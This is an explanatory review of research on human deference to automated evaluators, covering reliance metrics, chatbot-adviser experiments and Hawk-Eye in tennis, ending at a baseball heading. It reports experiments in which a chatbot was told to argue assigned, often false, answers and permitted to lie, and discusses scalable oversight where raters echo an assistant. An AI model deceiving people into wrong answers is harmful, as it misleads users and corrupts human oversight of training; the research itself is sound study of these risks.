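# Whether people defer to AI evaluators that have access to ground-truth feedback

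## What it means for an evaluator to know the right answer

An automated evaluator is a system that judges whether an answer, an action or a piece of work is right. Many learner drivers have one on their phones, in an app that marks practice questions. If a learner answers a question about stopping distances in the rain and the app marks her wrong, she will probably accept the correction, and she has good reason to, because the app compares her answer with an official key. Suppose the makers replace the key with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which works out its own answer to each question. The learner would no longer have the same reason to accept the app's corrections, but she couldn't tell this from the screen, and she might accept them just as readily.

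Researchers call the fact that settles a question its *ground truth*, such as where a ball landed or what a biopsy showed. An evaluator has *privileged access* when it can draw on ground truth, or on evidence close to it, that the person lacks. A person *defers* when she replaces her own judgment with the evaluator's because the evaluator gave it. The questions are whether people defer to evaluators with privileged access, how much of that deference is due to the access and how much to an air of authority, and how it changes when the access is partial, false or impossible to check.

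### Four kinds of access

Saying that a machine "knows the answer" can mean several things. In the strongest sense, the evaluator observes the relevant fact as it judges. An app with the official answer key does this, as does a program that runs code to see whether it crashes. Ball-tracking systems in tennis come close. Such evaluators still make mistakes, but these come from faults in the instrument, such as a misprinted key or a badly chosen test.

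Other evaluators have learned from past cases with confirmed outcomes. They apply a statistical rule to a new case without seeing its answer, and the accuracy of such rules varies widely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of human judgments for which AI advice was also available. In one, a model trained on hotel reviews of known origin could tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones 87% of the time, while people managed 51%. In another, a model trained on the records of more than 110,000 sentenced offenders in Pennsylvania predicted whether an offender would be arrested again within three years. It was right in 67% of the cases used in the reanalysis. Both models learned from ground truth, so knowing only that an evaluator did so is little help in deciding how far to rely on it.

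A weather forecasting system has a weaker kind of access to the right answer. People can check each forecast against the next day's weather and record how often the system is right. But when it issues a forecast, neither the system nor its audience has seen that weather.

Finally, an evaluator may have no access to the right answers but be described as having it on a label, on a sales page or by an experimenter. Experimenters often have practical reasons to simulate an AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice, seven of which simulated the AI. Participants in such studies respond to what they believe about the system, so the results are useful for studying perceived authority but less useful for predicting how people would treat a real system after a month of its errors.

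### What the person can see

Whether the person can see the right answer is separate from whether the evaluator can. If the learner driver sees the official rule as soon as the app marks her answer, she can check the verdict, and if she then accepts it she is agreeing with the rule, not deferring to the app. If she sees the rule only at the end of the week, it is too late to help her judge that verdict, but she can use it to work out how often the app is right. If she sees part of the evidence, such as one highlighted sentence from the highway code, it could settle the matter or merely make a wrong verdict look justified. If she sees only the red cross, she has just the app's reputation to go on.

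The phrase "ground-truth feedback" is ambiguous unless the writer says who receives the feedback. In the rearrest experiment, participants learned the true outcome for the first 14 offenders and saw the model's predictions only for later ones. They could learn something from the feedback about the task and their own judgment, but nothing about the model's accuracy. A careless summary might still say that participants had both feedback and AI advice.

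### Outcomes that a decision hides

Sometimes the decision under study prevents anyone from learning the ground truth. A judge who detains a defendant before trial will never learn whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, named this difficulty. The "labels" are the recorded outcomes, which exist only for the cases that a human decision-maker selected.

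The court file may even contain an apparent answer for defendants who were detained. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that these defendants in practice always appear in court, since the jail brings them there, so a model that took the files at face value would count them as reliable. Excluding them does not solve the problem either. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained only on observed outcomes learns only about people a human had already selected, a narrower group than the one its users want predictions for. Even for released defendants, the file records a proxy, such as rearrest, for the conduct the court cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes only in the families they choose to investigate.

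Some disagreements between people and machines are impossible to settle. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem in small loans. When an officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But there was no such record if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted. Repayment records could therefore be used to check whether officers should defer to the model when it was more cautious than they were, but not when it was more willing to lend.

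A randomised trial can show whether an evaluator changes people's error rate even when some of their errors are never observed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that a formula computes from age and criminal history. The court sees the error when the judge releases someone who then offends or fails to appear, but not when the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved. The number of hidden errors equals the number of people who would have behaved if released, minus the number whom the judge released and who did behave. Randomisation makes the first number the same on average with and without the score, so it cancels when researchers compare the two groups. They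 can therefore estimate whether the score changes the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself. The study found no significant improvement.

### Counting deference

The same trial shows why agreement is a poor measure of deference. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of the hearings where the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points. Only that increase could reflect the score's influence; the rest of the agreement arose independently.

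Most experimenters therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then let the person revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas in common use. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The *switch fraction*, or switch rate, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed her answer to match the system's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

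These figures describe behaviour but don't show whether it was wise. When a person and an evaluator initially disagree on a yes/no question, four results are possible.

| Person's first answer | Evaluator's judgment | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct deference |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
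| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of switches in the top two rows, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of kept answers in the bottom two. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use these rates. An older method, just as common in their sample, uses only the advice and the final decision. It therefore counts a person who was wrong from the start and received wrong advice as over-reliant, even though the advice changed nothing.

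A single score that combines responses to correct and incorrect advice can mislead. If most of the advice is correct, the score rises when people follow more advice of every sort, even if they get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice.

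The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues shows the opposite tendency. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence of discernment because they mostly kept their answer in either case. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so people who always switched would have been right that often. The participants were right in about 52% of them, as calculated from the published averages.

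Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. A person may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to do otherwise. Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance only where they have the ground truth, and these measures are hard to apply to conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that a chatbot's reply can be partly right, that its influence may spread over many turns, and that questions about a career or a relationship have no agreed answer.

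### Who is right when the two disagree

How much deference would make sense? Take a yes/no question, a person who is right 60% of the time and an evaluator who is right 90% of the time, and assume that their errors are independent. In 100 questions both are right in 54 and both are wrong in 4. The evaluator alone is right in 36, the person alone in 6. They disagree 42 times, and the evaluator is right in 36 of those, or 86%. In general, if the person's accuracy is *p* and the evaluator's is *q*, the chance that the evaluator is right in a disagreement is

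*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

If a person and an evaluator are each right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the evaluator is right in half of their disagreements. Its accuracy alone therefore can't justify deference. A novice has strong reason to defer to it, but a person who is just as accurate has no particular reason to.

The person who is right 60% of the time would reach 90% by always giving way, but only about 71% if she switched and held out at the average rates that Berger and colleagues found. Always giving way would still mean accepting a wrong verdict in one disagreement out of seven. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) summarises the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. That definition is based on outcomes, so those cases count as failures, even though giving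 way is still the best policy for someone who cannot tell good verdicts from bad.

Suppose the same person is told that the evaluator has the answer key, and she thinks there is an even chance that this is true. The evaluator is right 99% of the time with the key and 55% without it. Its average accuracy is therefore 77%, and the formula gives about a 69% chance that it is right when they disagree. She should still defer, but the 69% averages over two different situations. If the evaluator has the key, it is right in more than 98% of disagreements, but if it doesn't, it is right in only 45%, and she would do better to trust herself. A disagreement is also weak evidence that the evaluator lacks the key, because it disagrees with her more often without one. After a disagreement, her estimate that it has the key should fall from 50% to about 45%.

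This reasoning assumes that the person formed her view before seeing the evaluator's verdict, that she knows how accurate she and the evaluator are, and that neither accuracy varies from question to question. But people are surer of some answers than of others, and a person with a specific reason for confidence may be right to keep her answer even if the evaluator is more accurate on average. When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the evaluator can disagree and both be wrong.

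Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose that the 60% person and the 90% evaluator stumble over the same confusing questions, so that both are wrong in 8 cases out of 100 where independence would predict 4. They now disagree only 34 times, and the evaluator is right in 32 of them, or 94%. Deference looks even better. Agreement, on the other hand, is worth less: an answer they share is right 88% of the time, down from 93%. At the extreme, the person misses every error that the evaluator makes, and then she can never correct it. (If the two are equally accurate, the figure for disagreements stays at 50% however much their errors overlap.)

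There is evidence that errors do overlap. Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI. This tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but went against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If errors were independent and the people equally able, both figures would equal the tiebreaker's accuracy.

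### Why alignment researchers care

This matters to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers train AI models partly on paid human raters' judgments of which outputs are good. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that the tasks AI can do grow harder with progress, while the tasks people can reliably judge do not. *Scalable oversight* tries to close that gap by giving raters AI help. For example, a rater who could never find a subtle bug in a large program may be able to confirm one that an assistant points out. Leike says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, since it soon has to do work that the rater cannot evaluate directly. One test he recommends is to plant a flaw in a real answer, show raters either the original or the flawed version at random, and see whether the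 assistant helps them find the flaw. The researchers then know the right answer, but the raters do not. If a rater only repeats the assistant's verdict instead of confirming the bug herself, she adds no check, and her label passes the assistant's mistakes into the next model's training as human judgment.

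## People advised by a chatbot, with and without being shown the answers

If people defer to an evaluator because it knows the right answer, they should follow one that is always right more than one that is always wrong, but only if they can tell the two apart. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that varied how often a chatbot adviser was right and whether people saw the correct answers afterwards. They preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing the data.

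### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each choice from 0% to 100%. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard and enjoy arguing about. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It goes down, because the rock displaces its weight in water when it is in the canoe but only its volume when it sinks. Participants got about half of the questions right, about what guessing would give.

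Participants then had five short text conversations with an adviser, each about a question they had already answered, and could revise their answer afterward. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Participants knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all four, in two or in none. For each participant, the researchers chose two questions she had confidently got right and two she had confidently got wrong. The adviser agreed with her on two of the four and disagreed on the other two. An adviser that was always right therefore agreed with her correct answers and disagreed with her wrong ones, while one that was always wrong did the reverse.

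In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant. The main outcome measure is the switch rate, the share of participants who then adopted the chatbot's answer. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after submitting their revised one, so it could inform only their later choices.

### What seeing the answers changed

All 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 saw the answers. The researchers chose a last question that the student had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right about it in about half the cases. Students switched answers 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four.

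The 61% switching rate should be compared with how often students would have switched anyway. Their average confidence in their original answers to the final question was only 21%, and an unsure person may change her answer on a second attempt regardless of advice. The researchers put the chance of this at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is her confidence, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time. The average came to 40%. The switching rate for a chatbot that had already made four errors was about 21 percentage points higher, which is less alarming than the 61% alone.

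Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the answers. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time. An adviser that was always right, as if it had the answer key, influenced them no more than one that was always wrong.

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in relevant ways. People might also follow anyone on a question they have no view about. Experiment 3 addressed both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to see the answers or not, and by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a case of over-reliance. Instead of a conversation, some students got a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct.

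The table gives the switch rates on the last question in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Adviser | Answers shown? | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
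| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 3, the adviser's record made a large difference when students were shown the answers. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong did slightly better than the one that had always been right, though the difference could be due to chance. Feedback also made students more likely to follow a reliable adviser when it was wrong. Those who had watched it get four questions out of four right let it talk them out of a correct answer 67% of the time, against 38% for those who had the same adviser but never saw the answers.

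The hints help to separate the authority of an AI from the force of its arguments. Without feedback, fewer than one in five students followed a hint labelled as coming from an AI. Conversation more than doubled that rate, although nobody had told those students that their adviser was a machine. The adviser's record also mattered for hints, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable sign that it affected the switch rate less than in conversation. A simple explanation that fits these results is that students learned how reliable the adviser's answers were, as they might with any signal, and that conversation added some persuasion whatever the record.

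### Chatbots against people

For Experiment 4 the researchers recruited adults online, used the newer GPT-5, and had some participants advise others. These human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and about half the time it was not the one they had chosen themselves. Everyone receiving advice saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, people ended on the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and on the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures overstate how often advisers changed people's minds, because they include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. The last question gives a better comparison because the adviser always disagreed. On that question, people ended on the adviser's answer 90% of the time when a chatbot had a perfect record and 51% of the time when a human did.

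The details suggest that this came from what the advisers wrote rather than from respect for machines. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot. Most people who had talked to the chatbot guessed correctly, but those who had talked to a person were split almost evenly, and they switched about equally often whichever they believed. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the right answer (one supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), while the chatbot did so in about 5%.

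This may also explain why a perfect record helped the human advisers so little. Their switch rate was 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one. People noticed the perfect records, judging that the always-right humans and the always-right chatbots had made errors about equally often. But they rated the chatbots as more reliable, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.3. An adviser who reaches the right answer through an absurd argument looks lucky, and it is reasonable to give her less credit. Jones and colleagues also consider that people may expect machines to behave consistently and so read more into their past performance.

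### Trust that starts high

When the chatbot disagreed with people in the first conversation of Experiment 4, they switched their answers 83% of the time, although the researchers had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, students' willingness to switch fell over the first four conversations, from 56% to 35% if the chatbot was always wrong and from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time. In Experiment 2, where students had no feedback, their willingness to switch showed no systematic change. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see errors.

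In earlier research on human advisers, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain. They also found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions, which makes the chatbot's starting position more striking.

Still, the conclusion is a little too strong, because people do seem to give credit for a good record when the switch rate has room to rise. A rate that starts at 83% has little room. There was more in Experiment 3, because students were so sure of their answers, and feedback had about equal effects in both directions. It raised the switch rate by 29 points for the adviser with a perfect record and lowered it by 27 for the one with no successes. Experiment 4 included a planned test of whether a good record raises trust above its starting level, and the rise from 83% to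 90% was not significant. But the chatbot had defended true answers in most of the first conversations and only half of the last ones, which biased the comparison against finding a rise. When the researchers compared conversations in which the truth of the chatbot's answer did not depend on its record, the rate rose from 74% to 90%, which was significant in one analysis and marginal in another.

### Spotting a false claim without doubting its source

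The chatbots won people over 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% of the time when arguing for a false one. The researchers compared these rates to test whether people could manage without feedback because false claims are harder to defend. To keep the comparison fair, they pooled the four experiments but included only conversations in which the truth of the chatbot's answer was independent of its record.

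Almost all of that advantage came from people who were already confident. In the researchers' statistical model, the advantage was about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. It grew because confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. Over that range, the predicted chance of being talked out of an answer fell from 82% to 60% for people who were right, but only from 83% to 77% for people who were wrong. Truth had no advantage with one-line hints, so the difference seems to emerge from the exchange of arguments. Some false answers are hard to defend under questioning. For example, one item describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of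 conversations.

This protection is limited. Participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The advantage may also not come from truth itself. A chatbot may argue better for the answer it would have given unprompted, which was usually correct on these questions. If so, the advantage would disappear wherever the model's unprompted answer is wrong.

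People who resisted false claims did not come to distrust the adviser who made them. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, students switched answers 53% of the time when the always-wrong adviser contradicted them and 83% of the time when the always-right one did. On the last question, they followed both advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

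Students' ratings of the advisers, collected at the end, were somewhat more discerning. Even without feedback, students in Experiment 2 estimated that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the other two. Students in Experiment 1, who did get feedback, gave the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life, although 61% of them had just followed it in the experiment. They were much worse at guessing why it was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them, but they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. Students also didn't always notice how often an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 3, their estimates tracked its actual record only if they had seen the answers.

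A seven-point rating can also show slight doubt that a choice between two answers cannot. People may think poorly of an adviser and still prefer its answer to their own guess, and they may be right to do so.

### Whether following after four errors is irrational

Imagine a student who comes to the experiment expecting chatbots to be right nine times out of ten. She holds this view about as firmly as if she had watched one answer ten questions and get one wrong. Statisticians would describe her prior belief as worth nine successes and one failure, and she can update it by adding whatever she observes to the count. Her expected accuracy for the chatbot is the number of successes divided by the total. After she sees it make four errors, that becomes

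9 / (9 + 1 + 4) = 9/14, or about 64%.

The chatbot is still better than a guess. It would take eight errors in a row to bring her estimate down to 50%.

Whether a student should switch to the chatbot's answer also depends on her own accuracy. On the last question of Experiment 1, students' original answers were right about half the time. If she assumes the same of herself, the formula for disagreements in the previous section gives the chatbot a 64% chance of being right. If she instead goes by her stated confidence, which was 21% on a scale where zero means a coin toss, she has about a 60% chance of being right on her own, and the chatbot's chance in a disagreement is 54%. Switching is the better bet in both cases, though only narrowly in the second. The case for switching is stronger in Experiment 2, where students never learned of any errors and had no obvious reason to revise their expectation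 that the chatbot would be right 90% of the time.

Whether the 61% switch rate was reasonable depends on the prior, and small changes to the prior reverse the answer, so the rate alone doesn't prove irrationality. If the student had held the same expectation half as firmly, as if she had seen five answers, four errors would have lowered her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy to exactly 50%. Someone with no firm expectations, whose prior is worth one success and one failure, would expect the chatbot to be right only one time in six after the same four errors, and should do the opposite of what it recommends.

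The calculation also assumes that the chatbot was set up to answer correctly and made the four errors by chance. Suppose the student allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone has rigged it to give wrong answers every time. A chatbot that is normally right 90% of the time would get four independent questions wrong only once in ten thousand attempts, while a rigged one would do so every time. After four errors, the odds are about ten to one that the chatbot is rigged, and its next answer has only about an 8% chance of being right. The student's suspicion would have some basis, since the consent form had said that the study involved some deception.

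Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) that when people do not know how an AI produces its recommendations, probability theory alone does not determine how far they should revise their judgments, so there may be no single correct answer. In their experiment, 377 people judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21, saw an AI's verdict and judged again. People who were almost certain revised their judgments most when the AI contradicted them, although they should have revised them least if people treated every verdict as equally strong evidence.

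The confident students in Experiment 3 also deferred more than their confidence seems to justify, but the feedback they had seen about their own accuracy, as well as the chatbot's, may explain why. A student who is 95% confident on the researchers' scale thinks she has about a 97.5% chance of being right. Seeing the chatbot answer four questions correctly would raise her estimate of its accuracy to 13/14, or 93%, but when they disagree it should still have only about a 25% chance of being right. Yet 67% of the students who had seen the chatbot succeed in this way deferred to it. These students had also just seen that two of their own four answers discussed so far were wrong, though they had been confident in all four. If a student concludes that her confident answers are right only about 55% of the time, which was true across the experiments, the chatbot's chance of being right in a disagreement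 rises to about 91%.

### How far the results reach

The finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from undergraduates at one American university, because everyone advised in Experiment 4 saw the answers. The groups were also small, with only 35 people in the always-wrong adviser group in Experiment 2, and each participant contributed a single final choice. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the difference between the always-right and always-wrong advisers has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction, or about 20 points in the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3. These results rule out an effect as large as the one feedback produced, but people may still have learned a little without it.

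The students earned nothing for correct answers, and five conversations in one sitting poorly represent months of use. The researchers had also told the chatbot to persuade, to build rapport and to lie if that helped, whereas most chatbot errors are inadvertent and may be stated more tentatively. On the other hand, real chatbots are rarely wrong four times in a row on questions like these, so users would normally get weaker evidence of unreliability than the students in Experiment 1 did.

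The feedback was unrealistically good because it was immediate and unambiguous. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for an outcome and then not know how much the advice affected it.

### Learning about an adviser without the answers

Earlier studies had found that people can learn how good an adviser is without seeing any answers. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's task, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people estimated the years of historical events and received advice as a best guess and a range. Such advice can help people judge the adviser. An adviser who dates the signing of the United States constitution to 1450 clearly knows little, one who gives a range of nine centuries admits to knowing little, and one who says 1778 is close enough to jog the memory. A choice between two answers offers no such clues, and a fluent chatbot can make a poor answer sound plausible.

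*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) did use questions with two answers. Participants judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. Participants met each adviser about a hundred times. The 23 people who received no feedback on individual answers were still more influenced by the accurate advisers, but their explicit ratings did not reliably separate the advisers. This is the reverse of the pattern in the chatbot experiments. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since each adviser's influence was averaged over many trials, while each student in the chatbot experiments made one final choice.

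The proposed explanation is that people use their own judgments as a substitute for the answers. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The researchers adjusted the dots so that participants were right about 70% of the time. Participants would therefore agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. This gap is small but could become noticeable over a hundred trials. People can learn faster which advisers are better if they give more weight to trials where they feel sure, provided they are right more often on those trials.

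If *a* is one half, the agreement rate is 50% however good the adviser is, so participants can't judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues arranged for participants to be right about two of the first four questions and wrong about two, and for every adviser to agree with them twice. Participants couldn't rely on their confidence either, because the researchers chose some questions that participants were confidently right about and others that they were confidently wrong about. They could have learned how good the chatbot was only from its arguments, by noticing contradictions or nonsense, and four conversations were not enough for that.

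The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can judge an adviser without feedback if they know enough about the subject to be right more often than not and deal with the adviser many times. Users who consult a chatbot because they do not know the answer are more like the students.

Judging advisers by agreement can also mislead people, as Pescetelli and Yeung showed in a second experiment. They varied how often advisers agreed with participants independently of how often the advisers were right. Without feedback, participants gave higher competence ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Accuracy had some effect on how far participants followed the advice, but agreement had more. Even participants who received feedback after every trial favored advisers who shared their opinions. People will think an adviser is reliable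 if it makes the same mistakes they do, and without the answers they have little chance of finding out that it isn't.

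## Ball-tracking systems that overrule tennis and baseball officials

Unlike the students in the chatbot experiments, who could ignore their adviser, officials in professional tennis must accept the reading of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that measures where the ball bounced, once a player has challenged a call. A reversed call therefore shows that the official obeyed the rules, not that she deferred to Hawk-Eye, because she may still believe she was right. Her initial calls are better evidence of whether she defers, because the rules leave those to her and she makes them knowing that a player may ask for a review.

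### From camera images to a ruling

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras around the court. The sociologists Collins and Evans, in *You cannot be serious!* (2008), inferred how it works from a patent application and other public material. In each frame, software identifies the pixels that show the ball, then combines views from two or more cameras to calculate its position in three dimensions. A fast serve travels about 220 feet per second, so the cameras may not capture the bounce itself. The software fits a path through these positions, calculates where the path meets the ground, and compares that spot with a model of the court's lines.

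The men's professional tennis tour first used Hawk-Eye to review calls in March 2006. Officials call the ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading. Each player gets two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the official was right. After a challenge, a large screen shows the players, officials and crowd the ball's computer-drawn path and landing spot.

A 2007 match in Dubai shows that people can obey a ball-tracking system without believing it. Officials called a shot by Mikhail Youzhny out, he challenged, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball on the line, although it had left a mark on the court outside the line. His opponent, Rafael Nadal, told the umpire that the ball was out and, by Nadal's account, the umpire replied, "I know." Youzhny also thought it had gone out, but Hawk-Eye's ruling stood. Because the rules require officials to accept that ruling, their switch rate is always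 100% and can't be used to measure whether they believe the system.

### What officials called when they expected review

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prospect of review changes officials' own judgments. They compared officials' first calls in 698 men's singles matches, including 109 in which Hawk-Eye recorded the bounces but players could not yet challenge calls. Hawk-Eye measured every bounce, whether or not anyone disputed the call, so the study avoids the selective labels problem in research on bail and lending, where outcomes are known only for people who were released or given loans.

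The records contain the bounces and the winner of each point but not the calls, so the researchers inferred mistakes from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, or if at least three more strokes followed an out ball, officials must have called it in. If every stroke landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, or if a second serve followed a first serve that landed in, officials must have called a good ball out. For successful challenges, the researchers used the challenge records to recover the original call. They used video of 43 matches to check how well their method matched challenges to points. It linked 143 of 144 challenges to a point, and 136 to the right one.

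Review made officials more willing to call close balls in. Before review was introduced, they made mistaken "in" calls on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the shot, the score and the type of match. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower.

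Neither change is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.052 and 0.256). Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the two nearest 20 mm bands inside it by 14.5 points (*p* = 0.034). When the researchers used only tournaments they observed both with and without review, this difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant, though the sample was also much smaller. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. A leading official from the period told the researchers that training, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had stayed much the same.

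Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that officials took less care once a machine could catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, the rate of initial mistakes was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8, so the result is consistent with a modest improvement in accuracy or a very small decline. The exception was serves within 20 mm of the line, where the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

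### Why "in" became the safer call

If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, a successful challenge ends the point. But if she wrongly calls a ball out, she stops a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire must then decide whether the other player could have returned the ball, and award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that decision too, so an unsure official who wants to avoid a second argument has a reason to call the ball in.

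Within 100 mm of the line, challenges reversed 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials had still moved towards mistaken "in" calls, which players were more likely to expose. Dislike of being overruled would not produce this shift unless a reversed "out" call had worse consequences than a reversed "in" call. The shift makes sense if officials mind the aftermath of a reversal more than the reversal itself.

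Another possible explanation, closer to deference, is that officials repeatedly saw on the screen that balls they thought were out had touched the line, and came to trust the readings over their eyes. Before review, they called too many balls out, making 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. With review, the two kinds of mistake were almost equal, at 6.3 and 6.2, which would fit this explanation. The shift also seems to have grown gradually, as it would if officials were learning.

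Behaviour within matches fits both explanations. After a challenge showed that a ball called out had been in, officials called more of the later close balls in, a shift 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. When a challenge showed that a ball called in had been out, later calls moved the other way by a further 6.7 points, though the evidence for this is weaker (*p* = 0.078). Officials might change their calls because they have learned something about their eyesight or because they have just been embarrassed in public. Almog and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these reasons.

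### What the shift does to the value of review

A tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye might estimate how many of its officials' past mistakes a challenge system would have corrected. This forecast assumes that officials will keep making calls as they did before. The table compares the forecast with what happened, per 100 calls on balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" calls left standing | Mistaken "out" calls left standing | Total |
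|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Review, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Review, as observed | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If all mistakes are equally harmful and correcting them has no downside, review was about 32% more valuable than the forecast implied. But review left more mistaken "in" calls than forecast. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out" call, the forecast overstated the value of review.

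Corrections also have a downside when they lead to replays and arguments. If that downside is as bad as leaving the mistake alone, corrections are worth nothing, and the only benefit of review is that officials make fewer mistakes to begin with. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the table uses raw rates and the fall in initial mistakes was not significant after adjustment.

### Baseball's automated strike zone

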